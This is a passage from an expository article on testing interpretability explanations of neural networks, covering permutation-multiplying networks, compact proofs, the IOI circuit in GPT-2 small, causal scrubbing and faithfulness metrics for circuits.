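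Anthropic's inspection in February therefore showed only that the new SAEs were harder for people to use, which is a serious fault in a tool for explaining networks to people. It didn't show that they described the network less faithfully, and their better loss recovered is some evidence that they preserved more of what the network uses. Readability can't settle whether an SAE is faithful, since Heap and colleagues found readable latents even in networks with random weights.

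Smith and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to remove high-frequency latents. They added a term to the JumpReLU penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In the invented example, the squared frequencies add up to 0.25 for the first SAE and about 4.1 for the second, so the new term can distinguish the two SAEs even though L0 cannot. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, it removed most of the high-frequency latents, made reconstruction only slightly worse and tended to raise the frequency-weighted interpretability score. But the researchers warn that training may only have split each frequent latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* adds that if the frequent latents were real features of the network, splitting them could improve the interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful.

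## Three explanations of one small network that multiplies permutations

Because nobody knows the correct explanation of a large language model in advance, some researchers study networks small enough to examine completely. One such network has a single hidden layer, often with 128 neurons, and learns to multiply permutations, a task that mathematicians understand well. In 2023 one team concluded that the network multiplies matrices, and in 2024 another concluded that it sorts permutations into sets. Both teams had inspected the weights and confirmed their conclusions with experiments, but a third team then found structure that both had missed.

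### The task and the network

A permutation is a way of rearranging a row of objects, such as five cards. Multiplying two permutations means applying the right-hand one first and then the left-hand one. Suppose the cards start in the order ABCDE. The right-hand permutation moves the last card to the front, which gives EABCD, and the left-hand one swaps the first two cards, which gives AEBCD. The product is the single permutation that turns ABCDE into AEBCD. The order matters, because swapping first and then moving the last card would give EBACD.

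Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to multiply. The permutations form a group, meaning that combining any two, or undoing one, always gives one of the 120.

The network receives a left permutation x and a right permutation y, and gives every possible answer z a score:

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU( lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) )

For each neuron i, lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y) are learned numbers for the left and right permutations, and uᵢ(z) determines how the neuron affects the score of z. The network's answer is the z with the highest score. The inputs are arbitrary labels, so the network gets no information about cards and has to learn from examples how permutations combine. It typically memorises the training pairs first and only much later starts to get the other pairs right.

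### A neuron for odd products

A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to carry out. A product is odd if exactly one of the two permutations is odd. Some neurons in the network detect this. The left input contributes +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the right input does the reverse:

| Left | Right | Sum | After the ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
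| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |

The neuron fires only when the left permutation is even and the right one is odd, which covers half of the odd products. A second neuron with all the signs reversed fires for the other half. Together they indicate whether the product is odd, which narrows the 120 possible answers to 60.

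The even permutations form a subgroup, because multiplying any two of them gives another even permutation. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. For example, multiplying the even permutations by one swap gives all the odd ones. The two main explanations agree about the sign neurons, which distinguish even from odd permutations, but disagree about the other neurons, which do most of the computation.

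### Matrix multiplication

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network with a branch of mathematics called representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix, or grid of numbers, to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices mirrors multiplying the permutations:

ρ(x) ρ(y) = ρ(xy)

Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x. Representations that don't split into smaller ones are irreducible, and the permutations of five cards have seven. One of them simply assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

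1. It looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(xy).
3. For each possible answer z, it multiplies ρ(xy) by the matrix that undoes z and adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

If z is the right answer, undoing it leaves every card where it started, which makes the diagonal sum as large as possible. In the standard representation, the sum is the number of cards left in place minus one, so it is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

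The evidence looked strong. In the main network, the sign and standard representations accounted for almost all the variance of the input weights. Two patterns predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variance of the scores, and keeping only these patterns cut the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 70%. The team also recovered the matrices ρ(xy) from the hidden neurons. Ablating the standard-representation part of ρ(xy) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Ablating the parts of the activations that the algorithm doesn't use made no difference.

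The neurons devoted to the standard representation fitted less well. ρ(xy) explained only 11.3% of their variance, while the separate terms ρ(x) and ρ(y) together explained 76.7%. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the remaining 12% to the difficulty of multiplying with a ReLU. They showed how a ReLU can multiply in the one-dimensional case, but not how the network multiplies 4 × 4 matrices.

### Membership in cosets

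Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and examined each neuron's values before the ReLU. A histogram for one neuron showed only a few distinct values, and the value depended only on which coset of a certain subgroup the input belonged to. The group of permutations of five cards has 156 subgroups, so they could compare every neuron with every subgroup. The vast majority were almost exactly constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

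One of their examples is a neuron that helps to determine whether the card that starts in fifth place ends up in first place. The right permutation acts first and moves this card to some place q. The left permutation then fills first place with the card from some place p. The card from fifth place ends up first only if p and q are the same. The neuron uses these values:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
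|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value if p is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value if q is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

When p and q match, the values cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If p is 1 and q is 2, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2, so the neuron fires. This lowers the scores of the 24 permutations that would put the card first, which form a coset, relative to the scores of the other permutations. If p is 2 and q is 1, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs zero even though the places differ, so the network again needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and neurons that cover all of them can identify any permutation.

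Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the +1 and −1 of the sign representation. They argued that representations appear in the weights because a function that is constant on cosets often looks concentrated on a few representations. Ablation also supported their reading. When they removed every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two.

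### Interventions that could not tell the explanations apart

Stander and colleagues then tested the coset explanation by altering the network. If the explanation is right, reversing the sign of the left values alone should ruin the network, because matching places would no longer cancel, but reversing both sides should do no harm. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, since one neuron would then fire whenever the places differ. Noise that pushes the sums up should do more damage than noise that pushes them down, because a neuron must not fire when its sum is zero. All these predictions came true, and the researchers pointed out that the matrix explanation does not predict the improvement from the absolute value.

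Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 52 as hours do on a clock, so 50 + 10 = 7. The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, and 53 is prime. The only subgroups are therefore the number 0 by itself and the whole group, which leaves no useful cosets. The coset algorithm is impossible here, yet the interventions had the same effects:

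| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

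Wu and colleagues explain the effect of the absolute value by splitting the ReLU into two parts:

ReLU(s) = s/2 + |s|/2

If the s/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, only the |s|/2 parts matter. Replacing the ReLU with |s| then doubles the useful signal and makes correct answers more confident. Reversing both signs also does no harm, because it leaves |s| unchanged. Many algorithms could have these properties. Swapping the embeddings is even less informative, because it would ruin almost any network that learned different values for its left and right inputs.

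The coset explanation passed interventions that could have refuted it, which is some evidence in its favour. But the null model showed that these interventions could not distinguish it from other explanations. Addition modulo 53 may be an imperfect null model, because McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks trained on modular addition use "approximate cosets". A typical neuron's response follows a wave, so if the numbers are reordered around a circle to suit the wave's frequency, the neuron responds similarly to neighbouring numbers. They call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset, and conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. In support of this, networks that added modulo 66, which does have useful subgroups, preferred frequencies that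 match exact cosets.

On this view, the modulo-53 networks do something related to the coset algorithm. But any wave-shaped neuron with a ReLU responds to a run of neighbours, so finding approximate cosets adds little once we have found waves. The control is still evidence against Stander and colleagues' explanation, which requires exact cosets.

### How the neurons fit together

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation and is also nearly constant on cosets. Neither team had explained how the neurons combine.

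They found it by fitting matrices to each neuron's weights and looking for patterns. In the standard representation, there are five evenly spaced vectors, b₁ to b₅, that the 4 × 4 matrices merely exchange with one another, just as permutations rearrange five cards. (For four cards, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.) Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. The network had learned these vectors along with another vector, a, which turns each of them into a number:

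vₚ = a · bₚ

The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the card example could be such a list. Importantly, a is the same throughout a circuit, so all its neurons use the same five values. The circuit also has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors.

These two facts explain why the right answer wins. In terms of cards, and leaving out a constant and an overall scale, the circuit's formula gives

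score(z) = − Σⱼ ReLU( v at pⱼ − v at qⱼ )

The right permutation moves the card that starts in place j to place qⱼ. The answer z gives a final position for that card, and the left permutation fills that position from place pⱼ. If z is right, pⱼ and qⱼ match for every card and the score is 0. If z is wrong, some of them differ. The p's and the q's each cover all five places once, so the differences add up to zero and at least one must be positive. Every wrong answer therefore scores below 0, as long as the five values are distinct.

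With the values from the example, an answer that swaps the cards in places 1 and 2 scores −2, and no wrong answer scores higher. The right answer scores 2 more than the best wrong answer for all 14,400 pairs, because the score depends only on how z differs from the right answer. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance.

Their explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from 2023. Two of the irreducible representations use 4 × 4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues had expected it to be arbitrary which one a network learned, but networks learned the standard one much more often. Its smallest ρ-set has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other representation's has ten and needs 100. Across all the representations, how often networks learned each one followed the size of its ρ-set, not the size of its matrices.

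### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It builds on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works well without trying every input. They write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a number that is guaranteed not to exceed the network's true accuracy. For the ρ-set explanation, it works like this:

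1. The researchers label each neuron with its representation and vectors. The program checks that the labels have the claimed structure and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. The program calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, it calculates a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this lead.
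4. It counts the pairs for which the lead exceeds the limit. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

If the lead is 10 and the limit is 7, the real network must give the right answer. If the limit is 12 instead, the pair does not count, even if the network gets it right. A false explanation can lower the guarantee but never make it too high. Ablation and causal scrubbing, a related test, use only particular replacement values for the unexplained parts of a network, whereas a compact proof must allow for the worst possible values.

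Researchers judge the program by how close its guarantee comes to the true accuracy and how quickly it runs. A program that always returns 0 is fast but useless, while one that tries every input gets the exact accuracy without needing an explanation, but is slow. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method therefore assesses both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

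Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five elements. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of them. Checking the explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to try every pair. The advantage should grow for larger groups, because the time increases with the square of the group's size instead of the cube. The threefold saving applies only to checking an explanation, because these times leave out the search for one. In that search, the researchers ran the labelling process several times for each network and kept the labels with the best guarantee, which can't make a guarantee false.

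The coset explanation yielded a guarantee of 0% for every network, and the researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either. Under the coset explanation, a neuron's left and right values cancel when the product is in a certain coset, but the explanation doesn't specify how large their sum is otherwise. The program had to assume the worst about everything left unspecified, and the possible errors exceeded the lead. This result shows that the coset explanation is incomplete but doesn't refute it. Wu and colleagues concede that a less pessimistic program might have derived a stronger guarantee from it.

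For most of the remaining networks, the ρ-set explanation also guaranteed about 0%. When the researchers inspected these networks, they found that many departed from the explanation. In total, 45% of the 100 networks did so in one of two ways:

- In some, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.
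- In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The researchers suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms.

The networks that did fit had an average guarantee of 91.7%. Nearly all the others were just as accurate in practice, and their neurons also fitted both of the earlier descriptions. Someone who checked neurons one at a time would have given all 100 networks the same explanation. The failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to look again and discover that many networks worked differently.

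The explanation is less successful elsewhere, failing to fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four cards and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. The researchers also tried to prove limits on the loss, which reflects how confident the network is, but got no meaningful results.

### Later work on these networks and on modular addition

Part of what the teams saw in the weights now has a mathematical explanation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified network that squares its sums instead of applying a ReLU and trains on every pair. They proved that each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation, apart from a mirror-image version in some cases, and that its input and output weights line up much as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof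 uses an approximation, valid while the network's outputs are small, in which each neuron learns independently. The proof therefore supports the descriptions of single neurons but does not explain why neurons in the permutation networks share the vector a.

Researchers have also revised their views in a similar dispute about modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two algorithms that both place the numbers around a circle. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, which gives another point on the circle. In the Pizza algorithm, it averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. The algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on whether it could adjust its attention weights.

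Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded trained networks from the original study and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, the values entering these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what the Pizza algorithm produces. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. After comparing hundreds of circuits, they concluded that the Clock algorithm does not arise naturally in practice. As with permutations, the conclusion changed when researchers studied groups of neurons instead of interpreting the parts separately. Their result concerns the first hidden layer, but McCracken and colleagues found that deeper layers in transformers can also contain terms that depend on the sum of the angles, as in the Clock algorithm.

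### Whether compact proofs can scale

The original study of compact proofs shows why larger networks are difficult. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers have one attention head, which puts more weight on larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The more of this explanation a proof used, the shorter it became, but the weaker its guarantee:

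| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Splits the network into its main pathways | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also uses the explanation of how each pathway works | 70.2% | 2 million |

Guarantees weaken because real weights never match an explanation exactly. The differences look like noise, but a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 components each contribute an unexplained error of +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 10 in either direction. A proof must allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule out that all the errors have the same sign. In a deeper network, each layer can amplify the errors of the one before, so the proof may end up guaranteeing nothing even if the explanation is nearly right. Gross and colleagues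 identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle.

Compact proofs would be most valuable for large language models, which have far too many possible inputs to test them all. But both studies tested only single-layer networks, and even there the ρ-set explanation gave strong guarantees for fewer than half of the networks. A proof also needs an exact definition of success. Multiplying permutations has one, but nobody has written one for much of what people want from a language model, such as an honest answer.

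## Hand-labelled circuits in language models, tested again

Researchers study how a large language model does a task by looking for a circuit, naming its parts and testing it with interventions, since nobody can yet prove an explanation. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small gives every possible next word a score. It scores the right name above the other one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56 points.

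### How the heads got their names

A simple method solves the task: list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 heads in seven groups carry out these steps:

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
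| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Give the same signal by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

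The researchers worked backwards from the answer using path patching, which replaces a head's output along only one route, such as the direct route to the final scores. They took the replacement from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which left no repeated name to discard. For three heads, patching the direct route greatly reduced the correct name's lead.

The researchers then found that, at the end of the sentence, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. Two tests supported this. The higher a head's attention weight on a name, the more the head raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also passed the internal states for various names through the weights that determine what a head copies. The name was among the five highest-scoring words over 95% of the time,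 compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The evidence for some of the earlier groups is weaker. Wang and colleagues tested the duplicate-token heads' attention on random text but did not have time to examine the heads' weights. The induction heads behaved as usual on repeated text. In this circuit, however, they supply a position instead of predicting the next word, and the researchers did not work out how they do this.

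The researchers disabled all three name movers and were surprised that the right name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over the copying.

With everything outside the circuit disabled, the lead was still 87% of its normal size, a difference of 0.46 points. To check for missing parts, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close when the removed heads were random or made up whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of 3.09 points, so the circuit is incomplete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored better on faithfulness, differing from the full model by only 0.1 points, but it matched the model less closely when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups.

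The explanation did make a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

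### Whether attention weights explain anything

Many of these names came from attention patterns, and researchers had already argued about how much such patterns reveal. That dispute concerned recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, updating an internal state at each word. An attention layer then averages these states, weighting some words more than others, and the network bases its prediction on the average.

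*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) gives the example of a negative film review in which the word "waste" has a high attention weight. Jain and Wallace found that a very different set of weights, with the emphasis on "was", led to the same prediction, so the high weight does not show that "waste" made the network call the review negative. Across their tasks, attention weights also agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient.

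The arithmetic of averaging suggests why. The prediction depends on

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

where hₜ is the state at word t and αₜ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so if the states are nearly the same, almost any weights give the same result. In a recurrent network each state also contains information about neighbouring words, which can make the states similar. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in a simpler network where each state depended on one word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient was about 0.65 there and 0.37 in the recurrent network.

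Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Also, a second explanation does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that on two sets of news articles, a network with equal weights for all words did almost as well as one with learned weights, so changing the weights on such a task reveals little.

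To test whether learned weights contain useful information, they gave them to a small network that reads each word in isolation. These are its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on two of the tasks:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes in hospital records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
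| Taken from a network trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights were the most useful, so they are not arbitrary. On a third task, classifying anaemia, however, the deliberately different weights worked just as well. Attention therefore gives some information about which words matter in general, but is weak evidence of why a network made a particular prediction. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that it does not work as an explanation. But they measured people's trust and reliance, not faithfulness.

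In a transformer, too, an attention weight alone doesn't show what the head copies or whether later layers use it. Wang and colleagues tested both of these for the name movers. A head's label is less well supported when it rests mainly on an attention pattern.

### An AI agent re-examines six circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work out the roles of components in six published circuits. Two were for the IOI task, one in GPT-2 small (without the backup heads) and one in Pythia-160M. The other four were for comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which object is in which box.

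The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one component at a time. It could view attention patterns, patch activations and apply the logit lens, which translates an internal state into word predictions. It proposed hypotheses, tested them on its own prompts and revised them, using an average of 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and another language model, GPT-5, judged which published description each explanation matched.

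The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, though not consistently. A simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and could not run more experiments, did about as well.

Some of the mismatches cast doubt on the published labels. Tigges and colleagues had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the head's highest attention weight in only 42% of them. The head may still attend to the previous token in IOI sentences, where it got its label, but the label poorly describes its behaviour on ordinary text.

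The box-tracking circuit, in LLaMA-7B, raised a similar problem. Its prompts list the contents of several boxes and end with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". The published analysis labels 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each of them on 500 prompts:

- Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the right object in more than half of the prompts. The figures ranged from 2% to 90%.
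- According to the logit lens, some heads often promoted an object from the wrong box. One did so in 66% of prompts.
- Replacing a head's output sometimes made the right answer more likely, which suggests that the head had been working against it. This happened in 18% of prompts for the worst head.

The group may still retrieve the right object, since many weak contributions can add up, but its label describes some members much better than others.

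Haklay and colleagues also warn against trusting the agent just because it agrees with people. When they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the published analysis. During the experiments, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original, so the problem would have been easy to miss. Claude did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it could still guess an explanation much like the published one.

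The researchers mixed the Claude agent's experimental results with scrambled versions to test whether it used the results at all. Its accuracy on the IOI circuit barely changed until the scrambled part exceeded 70%, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain its success. Before that point, the agent could have been relying on memory, or it could still have detected the pattern despite the noise.

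### Interchanging heads that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. They exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately those that determine what the heads copy. The average change in the model's predictions gives a distance between the two heads. For each head, they then calculate a silhouette score:

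(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is its average distance from the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the head fits its group well, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. These are the averages:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
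| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups seem to reflect real similarities between heads, most clearly in the GPT-2 small IOI circuit. But the test covers only which heads belong together, and interchangeable heads can still have the wrong name. For example, the box-tracking groups got one of the better scores even though "value fetcher" is a poor description of many of the heads with that label.

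### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test of a whole explanation. Suppose an explanation says that the only thing that matters about a component's output is whether the input contains a repeated name. Replacing that output with one from any other input with a repeated name should then do no harm. Outputs that the explanation calls irrelevant can come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once and measures how much of the model's performance survives:

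share recovered = (L_none − L_test) / (L_none − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's prediction error, L_test is the error after the replacements, and L_none is the error when the replacements remove all the information in question.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to a two-layer model. The researchers had identified the model's induction heads and previous-token head by looking at attention patterns. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from unrelated text raised the model's error from 0.160 to 0.213, so an explanation had to account for this 0.053 increase.

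They began with the standard account of an induction head. For every token, the head computes a query, and for each earlier position it computes a key and a value. It attends where the query and key match, and copies the value. In the standard account, the query and value depend only on the token at that position, and the key comes only from the previous-token head. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together:

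| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets the query and key depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves the previous-token head and three other heads unchanged for the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
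| Instead treats those three heads, for the query, as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account looks right in the attention grid but recovers only about a third of the performance. The heads do pick out tokens that followed an earlier occurrence, but they use more information to do so than the account includes. The researchers had reservations about the 91% explanation despite its high score, because it leaves several heads unexplained. Their final explanation recovers a little less but is more specific.

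Redwood Research also tested explanations of a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. In the first version, two heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. This version recovered 88%. When the researchers added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket, the figure rose to 93%. More detailed claims about the third head lowered it, and the most detailed explanation recovered 72%. The researchers note that they could not have told from the 88% alone that the first version was missing something, because a wrong description can score well if it usually agrees with the right one.

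The percentages are also hard to interpret. The intact bracket checker is almost always right and very confident, so shuffling its answers produces a large error of 4.30. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have an error of only 0.57, which works out as 87% recovered. The first explanation scored barely better than that program. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanation, because the model stays overconfident after the replacements and its error is large whenever it is wrong. In a related experiment whose error also works out as 87% recovered, the model still classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

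Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop both causal scrubbing and the IOI circuit, later commented on the *causal scrubbing* post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the method's scores. He would have accepted 95% as showing that an explanation was basically correct, but did not know whether lower scores meant "mostly right" or "basically useless". He also reported that the method gave "mediocre results for IOI", and that the team stopped working on interpretability partly because of such findings.

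### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Many researchers now use software to search for circuits, and faithfulness scores also help them choose between the results. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score leads to the right choice. They ran four search methods on tasks with published circuits: IOI, comparing years, completing acronyms and completing Python documentation. They then compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method.

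For each circuit they calculated two numbers. The faithfulness score measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's while other signals replace everything outside the circuit. The behavioural score is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model (or, for years, a correct answer). They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the worse behavioural score. The replacement signals could come from other prompts, from an average over many prompts, or simply be zero:

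| Search method | Misranked, other prompts | Misranked, average | Misranked, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The first column is the fairest test, because the behavioural score always uses signals from other prompts too. Many of the misrankings in that column are between circuits that differ little. On average, the preferred circuit was worse by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points. On most of these tasks one point is 3 answers out of 300, so a different sample of prompts might have reversed some of the rankings.

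The two scores can also disagree for a harmless reason. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that reverses these figures has almost the same probabilities but gives a different answer, while one that gives "Mary" 90% keeps the same answer with very different probabilities. The second circuit isn't obviously the better explanation. However, two other common faithfulness metrics misranked pairs at similar rates, and some errors were large. When Geng and colleagues made random changes to the published circuit for comparing years and used zeros as replacements, the score misranked 53% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 26 points on average.

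Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. A circuit may therefore score highly because it works with the replacement signals, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less well.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score misranked on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried restoring up to 50 random selections of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, and checked whether the score now ranked the better circuit higher. A selection counted only if it also worked on the second set. This corrected the ranking for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

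The result is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replaced signals. The evidence would be stronger if we also knew how often the same search overturns correct rankings, since 50 attempts give many chances to change a close result. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues don't propose the procedure as a better score.

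Geng and colleagues' behavioural measure also replaces everything outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, so context distortion can affect it. They acknowledge that a circuit can give the right answers without using the model's own mechanism. They have shown that two intervention-based scores conflict and that the conflict depends on context, but not which circuit is closer to the true mechanism.

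The IOI circuit that people had found by hand did very well on this measure, giving the same answer as the full model 99% of the time. Versions of it with a fifth of their connections replaced at random agreed with the full model only 66% of the time. The published circuit for Python documentation agreed only 34% of the time.

### Circuits that are not specific to one task

A circuit can pass these tests and still reveal little about the task it is meant to explain. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, with mostly the same components important from one example to the next, and specific, with different components important for unrelated tasks. They automatically extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five language models.

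When the components were attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that process each position separately), the circuits were consistent across a task's examples. With one search method, components that recurred in at least half of the examples made up 89% of a typical example's circuit. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points.

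The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

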